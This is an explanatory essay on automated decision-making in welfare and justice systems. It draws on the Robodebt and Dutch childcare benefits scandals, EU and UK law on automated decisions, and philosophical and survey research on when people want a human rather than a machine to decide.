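An outside check also failed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, examined the scheme in 2017 and found it lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded in 2026 that a senior official, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled that investigation, and that another official, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet submission. It classed the conduct of both as serious corruption and cleared four other people, including the former minister Scott Morrison. It did not refer Wilson or Withnell for prosecution because it did not have enough evidence that would be admissible in a criminal court.

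Automation was therefore only part of the cause. A clerk with a calculator could have made the same mistake, and people chose the rule, hid its legal weakness and defended it. But the software let the government apply the rule to hundreds of thousands of people without an official looking at each file. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports that the Royal Commission described the automation as "extremely rigid", unable to depart from its defined actions.

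The government cancelled the debts and repaid what it had collected. It also settled a class action for A$112 million in compensation and agreed in 2025 to pay another A$475 million. These payments came years after people had borrowed money or gone without to pay debts they never owed.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud between about 2005 and 2019. It could demand that a parent who had missed a signature or a small payment repay the whole benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), a parliamentary committee's report, found that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned in January 2021.

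From 2013, software helped choose the victims. A model that learned from past cases scored applications for risk, and officials examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model counted not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk and that officials received no explanation for high scores, so parents could not find out why the authority had picked them.

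But the all-or-nothing repayment rule came from the authority's strict reading of the law, not from software. Parents could appeal to independent human judges, but for years this gave them no relief from the rule, because the country's highest administrative court upheld that reading until October 2019. So automation was partly to blame for who came under suspicion, and much less for what happened to them afterwards.

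### The law in Europe and Britain

The best-known legal protection is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must include suitable safeguards, but the article does not specify them. A benefits office would probably rely on such a law, so its claimants' rights would depend heavily on national law.

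A token human signature is not always enough to avoid Article 22. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores people's creditworthiness (C-634/21). A bank had refused a loan to someone with a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a contractor's score for benefit claims could fall under Article 22 if the officials who formally decide each claim rely heavily on it.

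In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complicated formula would not be. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

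Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of most types of stand-alone high-risk AI system, including those that help public authorities assess benefit claims. A person who considers that such a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, even if an official made it. Article 86 gives no right to have the decision changed, so the person needs another law for that.

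A duty to tell people that such a system is involved would help them use this right. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*, the May 2026 deal on amending the Act also set fixed dates for the article containing that duty. The rules for these systems now start only in December 2027, so Article 86 may be of little practical use to people before then.

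Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed new wording. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, says it would replace a general ban on automated decisions with rules that permit them more easily. Member states resisted. A draft of their first compromise text dropped the proposal, according to *The Digital Omnibus* by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that campaigned against the change. An explanatory note from the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate EU laws, shows that they were still working on a second compromise in April 2026. The original wording applies until the Council and the European Parliament agree on a change.

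Britain has already loosened its version of Article 22. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with new articles that define a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change, which took effect on 5 February 2026, as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. An organisation may now make most significant decisions automatically if it informs people and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Much will depend on what counts as "meaningful". Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act's Reform Pillars* notes that ministers can define the term further in secondary legislation.

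The stricter rules still apply to especially sensitive data, according to the National Law Review. This includes health data, so a British disability claim that includes a doctor's report has more protection than a car loan application. For other decisions, the new law relies on people to object after an automated decision, so how well it protects them depends on the notice they receive and their ability to act on it.

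### The case for a good machine decision

*The right to human decision* reports that the African Union, Canada, China, the EU, the United States and others have endorsed some right to have people review important AI decisions. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) considers the main justifications for such a right and finds none sufficient. The argument covers decisions that arise in large numbers and leave enough records for a machine to learn from, such as benefit claims, hiring and bail. It excludes decisions with an ethical component, including many questions that courts settle.

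Huq expects machines to make fewer errors overall than people in the decisions at issue. American law already treats accuracy as a property of a whole system, since even a criminal defendant has no absolute right to a correct verdict. A right to a human decision could therefore leave people with worse decisions. In 2018, under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a very effective program for finding dangerous water pipes. The people who made the decisions instead found defective pipes much less often.

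People may value taking part in a decision for its own sake, but Huq doubts that a human decision-maker always shows them more respect than a machine would. An overworked official may judge a claimant in minutes, dislike them, or make them describe their failings to a stranger. The official's reasoning can also be as hard to see as a program's. A machine might spare claimants some humiliation. Similarly, some users of a therapy chatbot found it easier to talk to because they did not feel judged.

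Huq proposes instead a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". It would require the program to avoid flawed data, meet the industry's usual standards, and comply with the law on due process, privacy and equality. Such a right could benefit everyone the program judges, while an appeal helps only those who bring one. Suppose a benefits office decides 10,000 claims and gets 300 wrong. If one in ten of the people affected appeals and every appeal succeeds, 270 errors remain, whereas better software would make only 200.

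| Arrangement | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|
| Present software, with appeals | 270 |
| Better software, no appeals | 200 |
| Better software, with appeals | 180 |
| Present software, no appeals, automatic review that catches half of all errors | 150 |
| Better software, automatic review and appeals | 90 |

Better software helps more people than the appeals do, even though the appeals are perfect. Automatic review could do better still, because a program can check every refusal without waiting for a claimant to understand the letter, find help and fill in another form. It could answer overnight and treat similar cases alike. These gains depend on whether the reviewing program makes different mistakes from the first one and rarely overturns correct decisions.

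The table also shows why the right Huq proposes can't replace appeals. Without an appeal, the 200 people whom the better software gets wrong have no remedy, however low its average error rate. Huq begins with such a case. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, lost out on housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake came to light only when a conscientious person looked into it. The right would also be hard for one claimant to enforce, since proving that a program is badly calibrated takes data on thousands of other people. A public auditor could prove it much more easily. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended both a body to audit automated decisions and a clear path to review for each person affected.

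### AI arbitration and what people find fair

AI is already used in arbitration, where two sides agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute instead of a court. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely on paper. The AI analyses the documents and drafts the ruling, but a human arbitrator reviews it and issues the final version. An American start-up, Arbitrus, has marketed arbitration in which AI decides the case itself.

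Two construction companies with lawyers may reasonably prefer a cheap ruling in a few weeks to a better one in two years. A consumer who accepts arbitration by clicking "agree" makes a less meaningful choice. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) argues that nobody should induce vulnerable people to give up basic rights in this way, even if a calculation suggests they would be better off. Courts in many countries will overturn an arbitrator's ruling only on narrow grounds, which usually don't include a plain mistake about the facts. A person who accepts an AI arbitrator may therefore also give up most ways to correct its errors.

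In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia asked people to rate the fairness of legal proceedings. The descriptions varied the judge (human or AI), whether there was a hearing, and whether people could understand the decision. Participants rated proceedings with human judges as fairer, but the gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing and gave an understandable decision. The belief that human judges were more accurate and thorough seemed to contribute more to the gap than doubts about whether an AI would let people have their say.

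*Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms* (Yalcin et al., 2023) found that people recognised the speed and low cost of an algorithmic judge but trusted a human judge more. Trust in the algorithm was especially low in emotionally complex cases. A benefits tribunal could expect more resistance to an algorithm's decision when the claim depends on someone's depression than when it depends on a payslip.

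In both studies, people judged imaginary cases and had nothing at stake. Someone who has waited a year for an appeal might value speed much more, and opinions may change as people get used to AI. People who believe human judges are more accurate might also change their minds if evidence showed otherwise. And a procedure can seem fair when it isn't. Claimants might rate a polite AI hearing highly, but it would be worthless to them if it never changed a result.

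### Whether the reviewer has to be human

A human reviewer was not enough in Colorado or the Netherlands. A reviewer of any kind needs several things that those reviewers lacked or did not use:

- no interest in upholding the first decision;
- access to the facts and the rule behind it;
- the ability to consider evidence for which the first system had no place;
- the power to change the result and order a remedy.

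A program could meet these conditions for many factual disputes. If the worker in the Robodebt example had sent in payslips, software could have read them, replaced the average with the actual earnings and cancelled the debt within seconds. The program would have to belong to a tribunal or another independent body, because the department could set its own program to favour itself.

The law currently requires more than an independent reviewer, because Article 22 and the new British rules both give people a right to human intervention in many cases. Human review could protect people whose cases fit none of the program's categories, though studies of human oversight show that reviewers often defer to the program. An office could test both human reviewers and programs with planted errors, then assign each type of appeal to whichever did better.

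A claimant may accept the facts and admit that the rule covers their case, but argue that it should not, for instance because they missed a deadline while caring for a dying parent. A language model can understand that argument and compare it with earlier exceptions. But deciding whether to make a new exception can involve a dispute about values, which someone with the authority to do so has to settle. *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions*, by Dignum, Michael and colleagues, also asks whom a person can confront if no human represents the institution. An independent program could correct the decision, but it could not answer for the institution's policy.

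### Who changes the rule

Robodebt's most important fault was in the rule it used to calculate debts, so correcting one person's debt left everyone else's in place. Schneider notes in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that tribunals repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging. The scheme still continued until 2019. Each ruling at the tribunal's first level settled only one case, and the tribunal generally didn't publish these rulings. The department could cancel that claimant's debt and not appeal, avoiding a higher ruling that would have bound it in other cases.

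An automated reviewer could have made this worse. If its programmers had accepted averaging as lawful, it would have quickly and consistently upheld the debt of everyone who had lost their payslips. A language model given the Social Security Act might have flagged that averaging conflicted with it, as the department's lawyers did in 2014. But someone would still have had to act on the warning, and officials ignored the lawyers.

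Who can change a faulty rule depends on where the fault came from. If programmers coded the law wrongly, the agency can correct the code. For example, Colorado's software asked caseworkers whether a claimant was a "beggar", though no federal or state policy called for the question. If the agency's policy breaks the law, the agency can withdraw it or a court can strike it down. If the law itself is harsh, as the Dutch authorities long believed theirs was, judges may be able to interpret it more generously. Otherwise, only the legislature can change it.

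To connect individual cases to the rule behind them, the Royal Commission recommended that the benefits agency have a system for identifying tribunal rulings that raise important legal questions and reporting them to senior officials, and that the tribunal publish first-level rulings that matter for later cases. It also recommended that independent experts be able to examine the agency's rules and algorithms, and that the agency generally stop collecting a debt while the person disputes it.

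Automation could make it easier to extend one successful challenge to everyone the same rule has hurt. When officials each use their own rule of thumb, those people are hard to find, but a program that records which rule it applied can list every affected claim within minutes, so the office could reopen them all. A legislature could require this. It could give a named official 60 days after a ruling against a rule to appeal or suspend the rule for everyone, and make suspension automatic if the official does neither.

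Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, argues that Australia's later reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the deeper causes of such schemes. Carney had ruled against averaging as a tribunal member in 2017. The Australian Government's official response records the Royal Commission's finding that Robodebt's unfairness and probable illegality were already apparent by then, but that the government defended the scheme and attacked its critics in the media. Programmers could have switched off the averaging in a day. The government stopped relying on it only in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General had advised that it was unlawful.

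## Decisions valued because a person makes them

Apologies, votes, pardons, promises and jury verdicts count only when the right person makes them. A program could have cancelled every Robodebt debt within seconds, but if the department had sent apology letters that software wrote and no minister approved, the recipients could fairly have said that nobody had apologised. Better software would have improved the wording without changing this.

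### How an act gets its force

In *Human Social Reality and Language*, the philosopher John Searle explains such acts by comparing ordinary tools with money. A knife cuts because of its physical structure, but a 20-euro note buys lunch only because people accept it as money. Searle calls the note's role a status function, which a thing or person can perform only because people collectively accept that it has a certain status.

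Such a rule usually has the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a cross on a piece of paper counts as a vote when a registered voter makes it in an election. The rules can build on each other. In Searle's example, certain sounds count as a sentence, the sentence counts as a promise, the promise counts as a contract, and the contract counts as getting married.

A status brings rights, duties and permissions, which give people reasons to act regardless of what they want. When a jury acquits a defendant, the guards have to let the defendant go, even if they think the jury was wrong. A program might judge guilt more accurately than any jury, but the guards would have no duty to act on its answer. The general argument that machines can do any task assumed that performing a task means producing the right output. For a verdict or a vote, the right output has to come from a juror or voter.

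### Whether machines could have the same status

Searle's formula does not require X to be human. People have already given legal powers to companies, which Searle describes as having no physical existence. A ticket machine in a car park makes contracts that bind its owner. A legislature could likewise declare that a program's ruling counts as a verdict, and it would count for as long as people kept treating it as one.

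Software could also gain authority without a law. Searle imagines a group that won't decide anything until Sally arrives, which makes Sally the boss even though nobody appointed her. If officials in a benefits office always followed the software's recommendations, and claimants and managers came to treat them as final, the software could gain authority in the same way.

Collective acceptance would let programs perform some acts more fully than others. A verdict or a pardon is what Searle calls a declaration, which makes something true by representing it as true, and it needs only acceptance to work. A promise commits the speaker to do something, so it needs someone it can bind, though this could be the company that runs the program. An apology expresses the speaker's feeling about what they did. People could agree to treat a program's words as an apology, but that would do little for a Robodebt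 victim who wanted a minister to show regret. Giving programs the vote would defeat the purpose of elections, since anyone who could afford the computing power could run a million copies.

*Restructuring Searle's Making the Social World* argues against Searle that collective acceptance cannot explain human rights, because people have these rights even where nobody recognises them. If these include a right to be judged by other people, a society could accept machine verdicts and still wrong every defendant. Searle's account of how machines could acquire the power to give verdicts therefore does not settle whether they should have it.

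### Rule by systems that citizens cannot follow

The legal philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, gives a reason for caution. By "algocracy" he means government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit how people can take part. His argument has two premises:

1. Legitimate public decisions must allow people to take part in making them and to understand how they are made.
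2. Growing reliance on algorithms reduces people's ability to do either.
3. Growing reliance on algorithms therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher adapted this from David Estlund's argument against "epistocracy", or rule by those who know most. If good results alone made a government legitimate, the best informed should rule. Estlund replied that a government that can coerce people owes them reasons they can understand. Danaher thinks results matter as well, since a respectful procedure that led to terrible decisions would not be legitimate either.

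Danaher gives the example of an Amazon warehouse where software has each item stored wherever there is space. Workers know that this saves room, but they can't find anything without the software. Similarly, taxpayers might know that a program selects likely tax evaders without knowing which facts lead it to select someone. Danaher thinks this is too little knowledge when the state can punish people. In his view, taxpayers need not follow every calculation, but they must be able to examine and criticise the factors the program uses.

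He doubts that human review would solve the problem. A reviewer can't question reasoning that nobody can interpret, and if a few experts can interpret it, citizens have to defer to the experts. But he doesn't recommend abandoning the algorithms, which may catch more tax evasion and show less bias than officials. He treats the loss of understanding and participation as a drawback to weigh against those benefits, and is pessimistic about avoiding it.

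Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, replies that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. Volkov adds that algorithms do not seem to be subject to such duties in the relevant sense, so critics of algocracy need a different argument. One possible answer is that the ministers who adopt an algorithm still have these duties.

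Danaher's argument is an objection to any incomprehensible decision, whether a person or a machine makes it. An official's decision is opaque if they cannot say why they trusted one medical report over another, while anyone can follow a published points score, even if a computer adds it up. Accurate explanations of machines' decisions would answer part of the argument. They would not give citizens a say in those decisions, but citizens can have one by electing the legislature that sets the rule.

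### What Americans would hand over

In *Performance or Principle* (2025), Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 American adults which occupations AI should take over. According to *Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026), each person rated ten occupations chosen at random from 940. They first considered AI as it was at the time, then imagined AI that outperformed people at the job's core tasks for much less money.

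Most raters supported full automation in 30 percent of occupations with current AI, and in 58 percent with the better, cheaper AI. Raters also answered seven questions about whether using AI in the job was wrong in itself, such as whether they would feel betrayed to discover it. Friis and Riley averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 7, and called an occupation morally repugnant to automate if its score was clearly above the midpoint of 4. About 12 percent of occupations met this test. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) lists some of the scores.

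| Job | Average score, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| File clerks | 2.17 |
| Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Athletes | 5.52 |
| Administrative law judges and hearing officers | 5.62 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 |
| Clergy | 5.91 |

In the United States, a file clerk might handle the incoming forms for a disability benefit claim, and an administrative law judge hears any appeal, so the first and last steps of a claim are near opposite ends of the scale.

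Moral repugnance explains only part of the remaining resistance. Even with the better AI, 42 percent of occupations lacked majority support, so at least 30 percent of all occupations lacked it even though automating them was not clearly repugnant. Some participants may have been thinking of the people who would lose their jobs.

The figures for single occupations are rough, because each rests on only about 25 ratings. The survey also described the imagined AI as becoming better and cheaper at the same time, so it can't show which change persuaded people. Public resistance to automation doesn't necessarily protect the workers who most need protection. The occupations that people resisted automating tended to pay more and employed disproportionately many white and female workers.

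*The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* seems to conflict with this finding. Most of its participants did not oppose using AI, but most of those who did said they would still oppose it if it proved beneficial. The two findings are compatible, because a minority can hold fixed views about each occupation while the majority changes its mind about many of them. People may also be wrong about what would persuade them, since they have not yet seen the benefits.

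### Distrust of algorithms, and whether it fades

The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* infers from the survey that acceptance will grow as AI models improve. But the survey asked people to assume the AI was better. In practice, people would have to be convinced of this, and they often avoid an algorithm even after seeing it outperform a person.

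Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey called this "algorithm aversion" in their 2014 paper, "Algorithm Aversion: People Erroneously Avoid Algorithms after Seeing Them Err" (listed in *Incentive-Tuning*, 2026). They found that people lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake. If a program is wrong in 10 percent of cases and an official in 20 percent, someone who gives up on the program after its first mistake has an 88 percent chance of doing so within 20 cases, even though the program makes half as many errors as the official.

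People's aversion to algorithms depends on the task and on how much control they have. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a study of customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, cites research showing that aversion falls when people see a task as objective or can adjust the output. In 2018 Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to use an algorithm if they could modify its forecasts even slightly. According to *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), ethical concerns strengthen aversion when an algorithm's advice affects high-risk decisions.

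Some people have the opposite bias. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) describes "algorithm appreciation", in which people are more likely to follow the same advice if they think it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. Experts in a field tend to be more averse to algorithms than other people are. In a benefits office, experienced officials might therefore resist the software while new recruits trust it too much.

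Experience with an algorithm can reduce or increase people's aversion to it, depending on what they see. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants became more averse because they saw the algorithm fail. In a 2021 experiment by Filiz and colleagues, people repeatedly predicted share prices and learned the result each time, and they came to rely more on an algorithm that predicted better than they did. Regular feedback may have made the difference by letting them compare the algorithm's errors with their own. People also got used to automatic elevators, though it took about fifty years. An office that decides a few appeals a year, with no clear right answer, can't give people regular feedback on whether decisions were right.

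Some reluctance to rely on AI has nothing to do with its accuracy. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 remote workers to sort images with the help of AI recommendations. A human evaluator's feedback could help them get a longer contract. They followed the AI less when the evaluator could see how much they relied on it, and their work got measurably worse. This reluctance could disappear if employers saw using AI as normal, even if the AI never improved.

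### What a preference for people is worth

In a market, a preference for human service works like a price premium. A customer will choose a person over a machine when

h > (P_H − P_M) + q

where

- h is the extra amount the customer would pay for a person if both did the job equally well;
- P_H is the price of the human service;
- P_M is the price of the machine service;
- q is the value to the customer of anything the machine does better.

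Suppose a session with a human therapist costs $150 and one with an AI therapist costs $10. If the two are equally helpful, a client who would pay up to $180 extra for a person chooses the human, because the price difference is only $140. If the AI's sessions become worth $60 more to the client, the AI's total advantage rises to $200 and the client switches. The human therapist could win the client back by charging $120, so a preference for people can sometimes keep work human only if the workers accept lower pay.

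Restrepo argues that a machine's quality can outweigh the lack of a human touch. He imagines an AI therapist that equals the world's best, knows the client perfectly, never tires and is available at any time. He asks whether anyone would still insist on a human therapist, or keep a sick child from a superb AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. In his model, a preference for people only increases the compute a machine needs to make up for not being human.

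This works as long as some finite improvement would satisfy the customer. Many clients would probably accept the AI therapist on those terms, since they go to therapy to feel better. Professional sport, the exception that Thompson and colleagues raised, is different because no finite improvement would satisfy someone who wants to see how fast people can run. Replacing the runner would take infinite compute, which the model rules out by assumption.

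The reason a job stays human also affects its wages. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, reports Restrepo's view that hospitality and live performance may stay human because replicating them would use too much compute. In that case, workers can never earn more than the compute would cost. This limit disappears if audiences insist on a human performer, because they won't accept a machine at any price. Pay could then rise as audiences get richer, although competition from other performers would hold it down.

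A price premium does little to keep people making public decisions. Benefit claimants don't pay for their appeals, so they can't keep human judges employed by offering to pay more. Taxpayers bear the cost, and a legislature has to decide whether claimants' preference for a human judge is worth the expense.

### Susskind's three limits

In *What Will Remain for People to Do*, Susskind asks what paid work would be left if machines could do every economically useful task more productively than people. He distinguishes three limits to automation. One kind, "general equilibrium limits," comes from comparative advantage, as in Simon's example of bookkeepers and stenographers. These limits may leave people with work, but not necessarily work that pays enough to live on.

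"Preference limits" arise when people care about the process as well as the outcome. They may find a statue more beautiful because a person carved it, or enjoy watching people test their abilities. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Kasparov hoped that teams of people and computers would outplay computers alone, but Susskind says it is no longer clear that a person adds anything to such a team. Yet by 2022 chess between people was more popular than at any time since 1972.

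Susskind is more sceptical about empathy, because people often confuse the usual process with the outcome they want. Accountants used to offer a personal touch, but many customers only wanted a correct tax return and now use software. He distinguishes understanding what someone feels from feeling it with them. Some machines already outperform people at understanding feelings, but he sees no progress towards machines that share them. A dying person who wants someone to share their suffering may not accept a machine that only recognises it.

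"Moral limits" apply where people think a human ought to perform a task, whatever anyone prefers. Some believe that only people can exercise moral judgement or be held responsible. The philosopher John Tasioulas sees a kind of solidarity when one rational being judges another. Others want human judges because people can explain their decisions, but Susskind points out that this is an argument about outcomes. It fails if machines become better than people at explaining decisions, and doctors already struggle to explain some of their diagnoses.

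Susskind expects each of these limits to weaken. Few people would insist on a human doctor no matter how much better the machine became, and tastes can change until people value a piece of music because an AI composed it. A moral objection that gives any weight to results will give way once the machine performs well enough. Only an objection that gives results no weight can hold at any level of performance, and he thinks even that will be hard to maintain as results improve.

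Chan and Kurtis (2026), in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, designed an experiment to ask about 1,500 American adults how much better an AI judge or autonomous weapon would have to be before they would support it. Someone who names a figure, however high, has an objection that progress could overcome. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) cites research on autonomous weapons which found that some people object out of moral conviction to machines making life-and-death decisions, while others' opposition depends on how well the weapons would work.

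### Quality or authorship

A simple way to tell these preferences apart is to ask whether someone would mind learning later that a machine had done the work, if the result was just as good. A patient who received a correct scan report probably wouldn't mind, but someone who had treasured a letter of apology probably would.

| What the person wants | Example | Likely effect of better machines |
|---|---|---|
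| An accurate result | A scan report | The preference for a person disappears |
| A patient, considerate manner | An explanation of a refused claim | The preference weakens |
| Someone who shares their feelings | Company at the end of life | It remains unless people come to believe that machines feel |
| Human achievement | A chess championship | It remains unless tastes change |
| A particular person's decision or regret | A pardon or an apology | It remains unless society changes who may perform the act |

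A claimant who wants a human judge at a benefits appeal may have several of these reasons at once. In the experiments on robot judges, the belief that people are more accurate explained more of the preference for human judges than the wish to be heard did. More accurate machines could remove that belief. But the high repugnance score for administrative law judges suggests that many people also object on principle. The office could learn more by telling claimants the error rates of human and machine judges and letting them choose.

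Even a firm preference for human authorship may keep only a small part of a job from being automated. Downes and colleagues asked academics and communications professionals what they would and wouldn't let AI do in their own work. One academic would let AI find the key points for a lecture but not write all of it, because "that wouldn't be my contribution". Similarly, parishioners might accept software that plans the week's services but not software that hears confession.

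Public acts can be divided in the same way. In 2005 the US Justice Department advised that a president may have someone else put their signature on a bill, for instance with a signing machine, but it did not suggest that the president could delegate the decision to sign. Reading 10,000 pardon petitions for ten minutes each would take a president almost 1,700 hours, so lawyers already read them and recommend a few. Software could do this reading instead and leave the president to choose from its list. The president would still decide whom to pardon, but a person might never consider the petitions that the software left off.
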